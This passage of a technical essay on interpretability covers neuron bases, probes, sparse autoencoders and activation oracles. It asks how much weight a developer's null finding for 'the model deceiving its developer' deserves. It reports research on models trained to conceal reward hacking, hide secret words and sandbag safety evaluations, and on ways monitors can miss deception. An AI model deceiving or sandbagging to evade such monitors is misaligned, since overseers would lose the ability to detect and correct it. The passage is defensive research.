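The same trick fails inside the MLP, where $g$ acts on each entry separately. Suppose the values going into a ReLU are $h = (1, -1)$. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(1, -1) = (1, 0).$$

Now rotate by 45 degrees first, which turns $(1, -1)$ into $(\sqrt 2, 0)$. ReLU leaves this vector alone, because neither entry is negative, and rotating back gives

$$Q^\top\,\text{ReLU}(Qh) = (1, -1).$$

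The negative entry remains. In general, no adjustment to the matrices before and after can correct for this, so rotating the neurons produces a different model. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the model's output, and with ReLU, neither does multiplying a neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Apart from these changes, the architecture fixes the axes. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which also fixes the axes because it multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

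The remaining part of a transformer is attention. An attention head compares tokens using vectors called queries and keys, and carries information between them using vectors called values.

| Part of the transformer | Changes of basis that leave the output the same | Privileged by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation of the whole stream | No |
| Queries and keys of a head | Any rotation of both together, unless the model uses rotary position encoding, which ties coordinates into pairs | No, or partly with rotary encoding |
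| Values of a head | Any rotation that the head's output matrix reverses | No |
| MLP neurons | Reordering, and positive rescaling with ReLU | Yes |
| Scores for the next token | Reordering only, since each entry belongs to one token | Yes |

So the claims "we checked every neuron" and "we checked every coordinate of the residual stream" differ in value, even if the developer used the same procedure for both.

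### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

The architecture can single out the neurons without giving them any meaning. Researchers first tested for meaning in vision networks, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) found no distinction between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them. If that held generally, reading a network neuron by neuron would be no better than reading random directions.

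Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by rotating a layer's activations and counting how many concepts its units still detected. They used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained here to recognise places. People had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours in a large set of images, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the researchers compared the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% with the regions labelled for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area in both regions, divided by the area in either, was above 0.04. After a random rotation of the 256 activations, the units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop.

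*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that random rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best combination of units produced by a random rotation.

These results support interpreting individual neurons, but they also show that a unit-by-unit search can fail badly. The rotated layer contains the same information as the original. If $f$ is the network up to this layer and $g$ is the rest, a network that computes $g(Q^\top r)$ from the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ classifies every image as before. Yet someone who searched only the rotated units would have wrongly reported that most of the concepts were missing. A search of the original neurons can miss a concept in the same way if training did not align it with a single neuron. The scoring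 rule can also hide concepts. Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responds most to lamps and a little less to windows counts only as a lamp detector.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the rest of a network could learn to compensate for rotated neurons. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell significantly, and retraining didn't restore it. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the network did about as badly as one whose frozen layers had random weights.

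The neuron basis matters, but it isn't unique. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting points and found that their neurons did not match well, even when reordered to match as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. A catalogue of neurons therefore describes one trained model, and a developer who retrains from scratch has to make a new catalogue.

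MLP neurons in language models are more useful than the polysemantic examples suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through these neurons are as sparse as circuits traced through the latents of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. In a task that required naming the capital of a city's state, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It proves that the best code gives each underlying cause its own neuron under certain conditions, including sparse causes, activations that are never negative and a limit on their total energy. It is unclear how closely real language models meet these conditions, and superposition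 is a reason to doubt that they do.

When judging a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, I would put more weight on the evidence from the 100 neurons than on the proof. If 100 neurons jointly control agreement, there may be no single "agreement neuron", and a developer who inspects neurons one at a time could miss a mechanism that someone else can find and switch off.

### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimizer

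The architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes, so a feature should be spread over all its coordinates. In a stream with $d$ coordinates, each would typically get about $1/\sqrt d$ of the feature's strength, or 2.8% when $d$ is 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. The Anthropic team later saw the same thing in their 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

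They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{s}\right)^4,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries. If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations were far above 3. After a random rotation, the same activations came out almost exactly at 3. The test works in one direction only, since a value above 3 indicates a privileged basis but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out.

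To find the cause, the team then replaced LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the coordinates, with a version that doesn't, but the outliers remained. They also suspected rounding errors, so they trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned just as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates the blocks used internally when all the blocks shared one rotation, but almost disappeared when each block had its own. They seem to arise only when many layers work in the same coordinates.

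That left Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step in effect divides each entry by its own size and moves along $(1, 1)$. If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam moves along $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. The two runs therefore start in different directions on the same problem. Plain gradient descent would move along $(3, 4)$ in the original coordinates in both runs.

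*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that, in general, Adam's path is unaffected only by reordering coordinates or flipping their signs. This is because Adam squares gradients entry by entry, which does not commute with rotation. Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which does not affect the output. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

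The Anthropic team only tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. A later replication tested it directly on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near 0, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is only one very small model, but the difference is large and matches the theory's prediction. Singh's analysis groups Muon, a newer optimizer, with gradient descent rather than Adam, so anyone assessing a claim about residual-stream coordinates should ask which optimizer the developer used.

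### A privileged coordinate may carry no concept

A privileged direction differs from a random one in some way, but that doesn't establish what it represents, if anything. LayerNorm provides an extreme example. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. The subtraction makes that direction privileged but also deletes whatever lies along it, so no later block can read anything there. Polysemantic neurons are privileged too, and they respond to several concepts. Models trained with random rotations performed just as well without the outlier coordinates, which the Anthropic team regarded as a side effect of training.

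de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much meaning the residual stream's own coordinates carry. They studied 12 language models from six families, using a test much like the one in *Network Dissection*. For each target, they picked the single coordinate that correlated with it best on one set of examples and measured the correlation on another. They did this with the original coordinates, with random rotations, and with a rotation trained to make the match as good as possible.

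When the targets were the units of another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. When the targets were linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, random rotation lowered the average correlation by 0.018 to 0.054. These differences are small but consistent across models. In all 12 models, the trained rotation did much better than the original coordinates on the linguistic targets. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each task.

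A model's own coordinates are therefore a slightly better place to look for meaning than random directions, but far from the best. De Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical". Their advantage over random directions is mostly learned. In the Pythia models, a family of small open models with published training checkpoints, the advantage was close to zero before training and grew throughout it.

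### Models that differ by a rotation

If only a slight preference holds the axes in place, two training runs should end up with very different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. It used Procrustes alignment, which runs the same text through two models, stacks their activations as the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert AR - B \rVert$. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$.

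McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. At most layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than predicting their average would have. Once the activations were rotated by $R$, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations were about as far from no rotation as random ones would be, with an average distance of 31.99 compared with an expected 32.00. Reordering the coordinates hardly helped, which suggests that the models were not just using the same axes in a different order.

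This is compatible with the agreement between models that de Varda and colleagues measured, because a difference of 0.02 in correlation is small enough to occur even when the rotation looks random overall.

The title of McCann's paper is somewhat too strong, because a rotation did not make the individual latents agree. The correlation between a latent's activity on one model and on another rose from almost nothing to between 0.25 and 0.44. Reconstruction can be good even when individual latents fire on different tokens. McCann also worked only with this 70-million-parameter model and a much smaller one that checks nested brackets, so the result may not hold at the scale of current systems.

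Developers who reuse a dictionary on a new model can be misled. Suppose a developer trained a dictionary on last year's model, found a latent for "deceiving the developer" and monitors the same latent in a new model trained from scratch. If the new model uses different coordinates, the latent's inactivity is not evidence that the model isn't deceiving the developer. Aligning the models first would help, but the developer would still have to show that the latent fires on known cases of deception in the new model. A milder version of the problem arises within one training run. A dictionary trained on Pythia-70m at step 3,000 failed on the same model at step 143,000, and a rotation restored most of its accuracy.

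In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) showed that the freedom to choose a basis exists in practice. He inserted fixed rotations into 12-layer transformers before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He could also choose a random basis in advance and train the middle layers to adopt it.

### Directions tied to the vocabulary

A rotation turns the whole stream, including the token vectors, so the angle between a feature's direction and a token's direction stays the same. That angle is a property of the model that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In Oskin's account, the unembedding supplies a privileged set of directions, one per token, in an otherwise arbitrary space. When he used these directions to align two models from different seeds, the frames for their intermediate concepts were still about 90 degrees apart.

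*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture ties many features to tokens. The unembedding and parts of attention read the residual stream vector $h$ through matrices. If such a matrix reads a feature as $w \cdot h$, only the component of $h$ along $w$ can affect the reading, and $w$ is the same in every context. The paper also argues that a token supplies the direction for its own concept, so the vector for "France" also points towards what the model represents on reading "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads showed the expected alignment, depending on the type of concept.

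This helps a searcher only with features that the model reads linearly, because the theorem assumes linear reading. Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear network in place of the usual unembedding. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, so the activations contained information that the probe could not extract along any direction.

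Much of a language model's intermediate computation also lies away from the token directions. Oskin found that attention's updates stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the model's final prediction at every layer. Turning the values 10 degrees towards the prediction did 64 times as much damage as turning them 10 degrees in a random direction. He concludes that the separation keeps intermediate computation from interfering with the prediction. A developer who looked for deception only along the directions of words such as "lie" and "deceive" would miss anything the model represents away from the token directions.

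Guda proposed in 2026 that directions can be privileged by their position relative to the model's own prediction. The reference direction is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, so it changes with each token and belongs to no fixed basis. Guda does not assume that the model stores the token's content along this direction. Guda removed it, ranked the remaining directions by how much activations vary along them, and used a rotation to scramble different groups of them while ten models generated text. Scrambling the top-ranked group changed the first token for 64% of prompts, while scrambling a random group had no effect until about the 23rd token on average.

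The evidence that the predicted token matters here is weaker. Disturbing the directions with the most variation would probably do the most harm whatever the reference point, and Guda lists a comparison with other tokens as future work. The prediction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, which is less striking than it sounds because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

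### Testing a claim about neurons

Rotations preserve inner products:

$$(Qh)\cdot(Qw) = h^\top Q^\top Q\, w = h \cdot w.$$

Any quantity built from inner products between activations and weights is therefore the same in the original model and its twin. These quantities include a neuron's input, a probe's score, and the lengths of activations and the angles between them. A dictionary latent's reading also stays the same, as long as the dictionary rotates with the model. The size of a single residual-stream coordinate, the kurtosis, and the number of entries near zero all change, so a claim about any of them is partly a claim about the axes.

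Suppose the developer now reports that no neuron responds to deceiving the developer. A reviewer can test the report in four steps.

1. Ask which numbers the developer searched. If they were residual-stream coordinates, someone could rotate the model so that one coordinate lined up exactly with the feature, or so that none did, without changing a single output. A feature of strength 100 spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates adds only 2.8 to each, which is below the threshold of 6 that the Anthropic team used for outliers.
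2. Score every neuron on labelled cases in which the model did and did not deceive its developer. Pick the best neuron on half of the cases and measure it on the other half, because the best of many thousands will look good by luck.
3. Rotate the neurons' activations at random several times and score the rotated coordinates in the same way. If the neurons do no better, their axes have no special connection with this concept, and failing to find a neuron for it is weak evidence that the feature is missing.
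4. Fit one direction that is free to point anywhere, and score it on the same held-out cases. If it separates them and no neuron does, the activations contain the information but no single neuron carries it.

The last outcome refutes "the model doesn't represent this", even though "no neuron responds to this" is still true. If the free direction also fails, the developer's claim gains some support, but only for cases like the labelled ones and for features that a single direction can capture. Steps 2 to 4 also need real examples of the model deceiving its developer. A developer who has none can test the search on other concepts, but can't say how well it would work on this one.

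## Judging a probe or a text readout that finds nothing

The last test for a neuron search is to fit a linear probe, a single direction that may point anywhere. A developer could skip the neuron search and report only the probe: "We trained a probe to detect the model deceiving us, and it did no better than guessing."

This is one of the better null results a developer could offer. The probe looks for a concept that somebody chose in advance, so it can't fail for lack of a dictionary entry, and its labelled cases let the developer count what it misses. It also covers every search along a single direction at that layer. A latent becomes active when $e_i \cdot h + a_i$ rises above zero, and a probe is free to use $w = e_i$ and $b = a_i$. If one latent separates honest cases from deceptive ones, the best possible probe separates them at least as well. (A combination of several latents could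 do better, because ReLU makes it nonlinear.)

But a developer has only the probe that one training method found using one set of coordinates and one set of labels, not the best possible probe.

### Two sound methods, two deception directions

Suppose the activations for honest and deceptive answers form two clouds of the same shape in two dimensions. The difference between their means is $\delta = (2, 0.5)$. Each cloud has covariance $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$, so the first coordinate is much noisier than the second.

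One common method uses $\delta$ itself as the deception direction. Another, linear discriminant analysis, corrects for the noise by dividing by the covariance:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{2}{4}, \tfrac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = (0.5, 2).$$

The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2}{\sqrt{4.25}\,\sqrt{4.25}} = \frac{2}{4.25} \approx 0.47,$$

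an angle of about 62 degrees. Neither method has made a mistake. The first direction describes how activations shift on average between honesty and deception, and the second is the better one for telling them apart. If the clouds are normal distributions and equally common, the first classifies 70% of cases correctly and the second 76%.

Now halve the first coordinate and double the second. The difference of means becomes $(1, 1)$ and the covariance becomes the identity matrix, so both methods return $(1, 1)$ and their cosine is 1. The best accuracy is still 76%. This holds for any invertible matrix $A$, including those that stretch and shear, because a probe can adjust its weights to compensate:

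$$(A^{-\top} w) \cdot (A h) = w^\top A^{-1} A\, h = w \cdot h.$$

Every probe in the old coordinates has a counterpart in the new ones that gives exactly the same scores. The difference of means transforms differently from the probe, to $A\delta$, so the angle between them can change.

Researchers usually add a penalty on the squared length of $w$ to stop the probe from overfitting, and this penalty depends on the coordinates. In this example, it replaces $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe in the original coordinates is $(0.4, 0.4)$, which is a third direction, and its accuracy is 73%. In the rescaled coordinates, the same penalty doesn't change the direction, and the accuracy stays at 76%. Yao and colleagues show that the penalty narrows the changes of basis that don't affect the probe from all invertible maps to those that preserve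 lengths.

| Result | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | Same | Same |
| Accuracy of a probe trained with a length penalty | Same | Can change |
| Cosine between two directions | Same | Can change |
| Number of dimensions a feature occupies | Same | Same |
| Squared error in rebuilding activations | Same | Can change |

A developer might report that no latent has a cosine above 0.5 with the deception direction. In the example, two directions for the same concept, derived from the same data, would fall short of that threshold. I would give such a claim very little weight unless the developer explained why that cosine is the right measure.

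### Choosing a geometry

Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product as an answer. It replaces $u \cdot v$ with $u^\top M v$ for a matrix $M$, which changes which directions count as perpendicular. They choose $M$ so that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is French and whether it refers to a man, have perpendicular directions.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out why the model's outputs can't settle the choice. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the model's final vector on input $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$. Replace them with

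$$\ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x), \qquad g(y) = A\,(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0).$$

Then $\ell(x) \cdot g(y) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y) - \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_0$. The last term is the same for every token $y$, so the next-token probabilities don't change, whatever $A$ is, and someone has to pick $A$ on other grounds.

A good choice of $M$ can reconcile the two methods above. With $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, the displacement that corresponds to a probe $w$ is $\Sigma w$, and $\Sigma\,(0.5, 2) = (2, 0.5)$, which is the difference of means. The two deception directions are therefore the same direction, expressed once as a probe and once as a displacement. The causal inner product links probing with steering in this sense, and *Beyond the Black Box* credits it with that link.

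According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues object that almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and that rescaling by a covariance can by itself make unrelated concepts perpendicular. Finding unrelated concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the geometry belongs to the model. The dispute matters a good deal for comparing directions, but less for a claim that something is absent, which can rest on held-out accuracy instead of cosines.

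Where researchers read the model also matters. In the residual stream, the rotations from the previous section preserve cosines. Queries and keys allow more freedom. Without rotary encoding, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the attention scores unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not properties of the function the model computes. Rotary encoding reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

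### Why a probe can miss a concept that is there

A probe reads one layer and, unless someone pools its scores across tokens, one token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind probed Gemma 2 9B for harmful intent in users' requests. They got the most reliable results at layer 20, either by taking the maximum score over all tokens or by reading the marker that closes the user's turn. They suspect that the model gathers information about the whole request at that marker. Nobody knows which token to read for "deceiving the developer". It might be the last token before the answer, or the word where the false statement begins.

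A probe can also fail because its training labels correlate with something other than the intended concept. The same team found that, in an early version of their data, only the harmless requests included questions. A probe trained on those data could have scored well by detecting question marks, and would then have missed harmful requests phrased as questions. Similarly, if a developer's deceptive examples are all role-played lies, the probe may learn to detect the tone of role play and fail to flag a model that misreports a failed test in an ordinary status update.

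A linear probe can fail even with perfect labels if no straight boundary separates the cases. Let the first coordinate be $+1$ if the model believes a claim and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let the second be $+1$ if it asserts the claim and $-1$ if it denies it. The honest states are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the deceptive ones are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both classes have a mean of $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero, and no linear probe classifies more than three of the four states correctly. Yet the product of the coordinates separates the classes perfectly, since it is $1$ for honest states and $-1$ for deceptive ones. Linear probes for belief and assertion would also work perfectly here, so a developer could find both and still miss deception, the concept they care about.

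A linear probe can also miss information in a feature that has several dimensions. Engels and colleagues found that some models place days and months on circles and use those circles in their computations. A linear probe can still pick out one day, because a straight line can cut one point off a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, Monday's projection onto its own direction is 1 and its neighbours' projections are 0.62. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, because the two groups alternate around the circle. Researchers can look for a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction, and the number of dimensions they find won't depend on the coordinates.

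A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, would solve the belief-and-assertion example, but it might do so by computing the product itself even if the model never does. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to catch this. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations but with arbitrary labels, such as a random class for each word that stays fixed wherever the word appears. If the probe does almost as well on these labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes need this check too, because with 1,600 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training set.

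For a null result, shuffled labels also show how much a probe's score varies by chance. On 100 balanced held-out cases, a guessing probe scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A probe whose true accuracy is 58% would score in that range roughly two times in three, so a score consistent with guessing on 100 cases doesn't rule out a weak signal.

Conversely, the way researchers split their data can make a probe look more successful than it is. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each hold one of five secret words without saying it. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from answers to unrelated requests. But Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may have identified the copy instead of the word, because activations from the same 20 copies appeared in both the training and the test data.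 A developer who uses models trained to deceive as positive examples should test the probe on copies left out of its training data.

### Probes against dictionaries

Smith and colleagues asked whether SAE latents generalise better than ordinary probes. They trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. They then tested on 3,850 requests from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

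The linear probe scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 on new requests of the same type and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the information was missing entirely from the SAE's reconstruction. Training linear probes on the reconstructed activations lowered AUROC on the unfamiliar set by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE tuned on chat. On familiar data, the drop was under 0.003. An SAE can therefore look almost lossless in routine tests and still lose information that matters on new kinds of input.

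This is the comparison's most useful result for the running example. A developer who searched that dictionary for a single latent that detected harmful intent would have found nothing good enough, although a single direction in the same activations separated the cases almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues don't know why. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or it may be a basic concept that the SAE learned badly. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the team used SAE latents to find the question-mark problem and then cleaned the data for both methods.

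*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) made a broader comparison over many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and corrupted labels. On average across datasets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, under every condition. They did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

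Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran the study closest to the running example. In 2025 it trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using instructed honesty and dishonesty and simple role play, then tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo, too, found linear probes better than SAE probes.

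These numbers are good evidence that probes can detect deception that researchers have set up. They don't show how well a probe would detect a model deceiving its developer for its own reasons, because there were no labelled cases of that to test on.

### How text readouts work

Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. A developer could ask one of these models whether the model under study is deceiving anyone, without building a labelled dataset or reading through latents.

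Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add an activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks. It answered questions about a model's system prompt, such as the tone it specified, and yes-or-no questions about a text. It also predicted the words just before or after the place an activation came from, a task that needs no human labels.

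Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a good reconstruction, and the training minimises

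$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The finished tools explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

Neither method requires anyone to pick a direction, but both still depend on the coordinates. If you feed an oracle activations from the rotated twin of its model, it receives vectors unlike anything in its training, although the twin behaves identically. Undoing the rotation easily fixes this. The squared error is a more serious problem, because it determines how much each direction counts. In the example with covariance $\text{diag}(4, 0.25)$, the two coordinates are equally useful for telling honesty from deception, but a text that conveyed only the first would explain 94% of the variance. The verbalizer would gain little reward for mentioning the second. If a model represented deception along a direction with little variance,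 that direction could easily fall within the 20% to 40% of the variance that the text leaves out.

Both methods also rescale activations to a standard length, so they discard anything the model encodes in length alone. Another model also influences what the verbalizer mentions. Before the reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model reading the text might be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

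A text readout's findings, like a probe's, depend on which layer it reads. The team studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. A verbalizer that read a layer just before the middle of the network produced texts about reward-model bias. Verbalizers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but never the motive behind them.

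### How reliable they are

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets. When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never stated, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. These were clear improvements, but the oracle still missed the secret word about four times in five. The oracles also gave answers when they had little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

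*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later test of the public Qwen3 oracles, was more critical. It reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. An oracle that works this way adds little for a developer who can already read the transcript.

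Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions and fed in activations from five neighbouring layers. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also trained oracles for narrow tasks, but these consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

Accepting an oracle's answer only when repeated samples agree takes little compute and makes positive answers more trustworthy. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When ten answers were sampled and at least eight had to agree, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed. This is a good trade for someone who wants to act on what an oracle reports, but a bad one for an absence claim, because about four in five cases end without an answer.

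Natural language autoencoders have the best record on real audits. Agents used one to find the altered Haiku model's hidden motive, even without access to the model's training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but none for the motive. The text that natural language autoencoders produce still contains many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading it for themes, trusting claims that recur over several tokens, and checking conclusions with other methods.

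### What silence from a readout means

Suppose the developer asks an oracle "Is the model deceiving its developer?" on every test and gets "No" each time. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the scores contained much information that the answers didn't. A reviewer should ask for these scores on the developer's tests and on cases where the right answer was "Yes".

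A verbalizer can also find nothing because it was run on too few tokens. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so nobody runs it on every activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test, they read 50 random tokens from each transcript. If a suspicion shows up at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) of including one of them, even if the verbalizer reads every activation perfectly.

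On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. But on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the texts revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The texts didn't mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model voiced it, so the readout missed a concept that was certainly present.

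The most worrying failures come from the oracle's own training. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of their secret-keeping models, expecting each to become a specialist in its own model. When the model being read had been trained only on the word game and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A linear probe could still recover the word from inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them. These oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so a developer would have seen an ordinary-looking answer without the secret. The effect was much weaker for models trained to refuse all questions about the word.

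A developer would naturally train an oracle on the model it plans to release. If that model already has a tendency to deceive, the oracle may learn to treat the tendency as normal and fail to report it. A LessWrong study of two models with built-in quirks found the same pattern, and argued that developers can't count on having an earlier version without the unwanted behaviour. This failure isn't inevitable, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their verbalizer from the altered Haiku model itself and it still revealed the hidden motive.

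When an oracle doesn't name a concept, that is stronger evidence of absence if its detection rate is 94% than if it is 35%. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the concept is present, and the oracle never names it when it is absent. After one reading that doesn't name the concept, the reviewer should lower the estimate to about 0.7% for the better oracle, but only to 6.7% for the worse one. Repeating the question would not help much if the oracle misses the concept for the same reason each time.

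A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. A probe trained on the right labels could then detect the trigger every time, even if the trigger never appeared in the text readout, however many tokens the developer read.

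## Checking whether the dictionary was large enough

A developer can train a probe for any concept that has labelled examples. With a sparse autoencoder, the developer sets the number of latents, but training determines which concepts get one. If no latent represented "deceiving the developer", the log would have been blank whatever the model was doing.

### Concepts the model knows and the dictionary lacks

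Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries by checking for latents that matched concepts the model had clearly learned. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but replacing "such as" with "especially" made it just specific enough.

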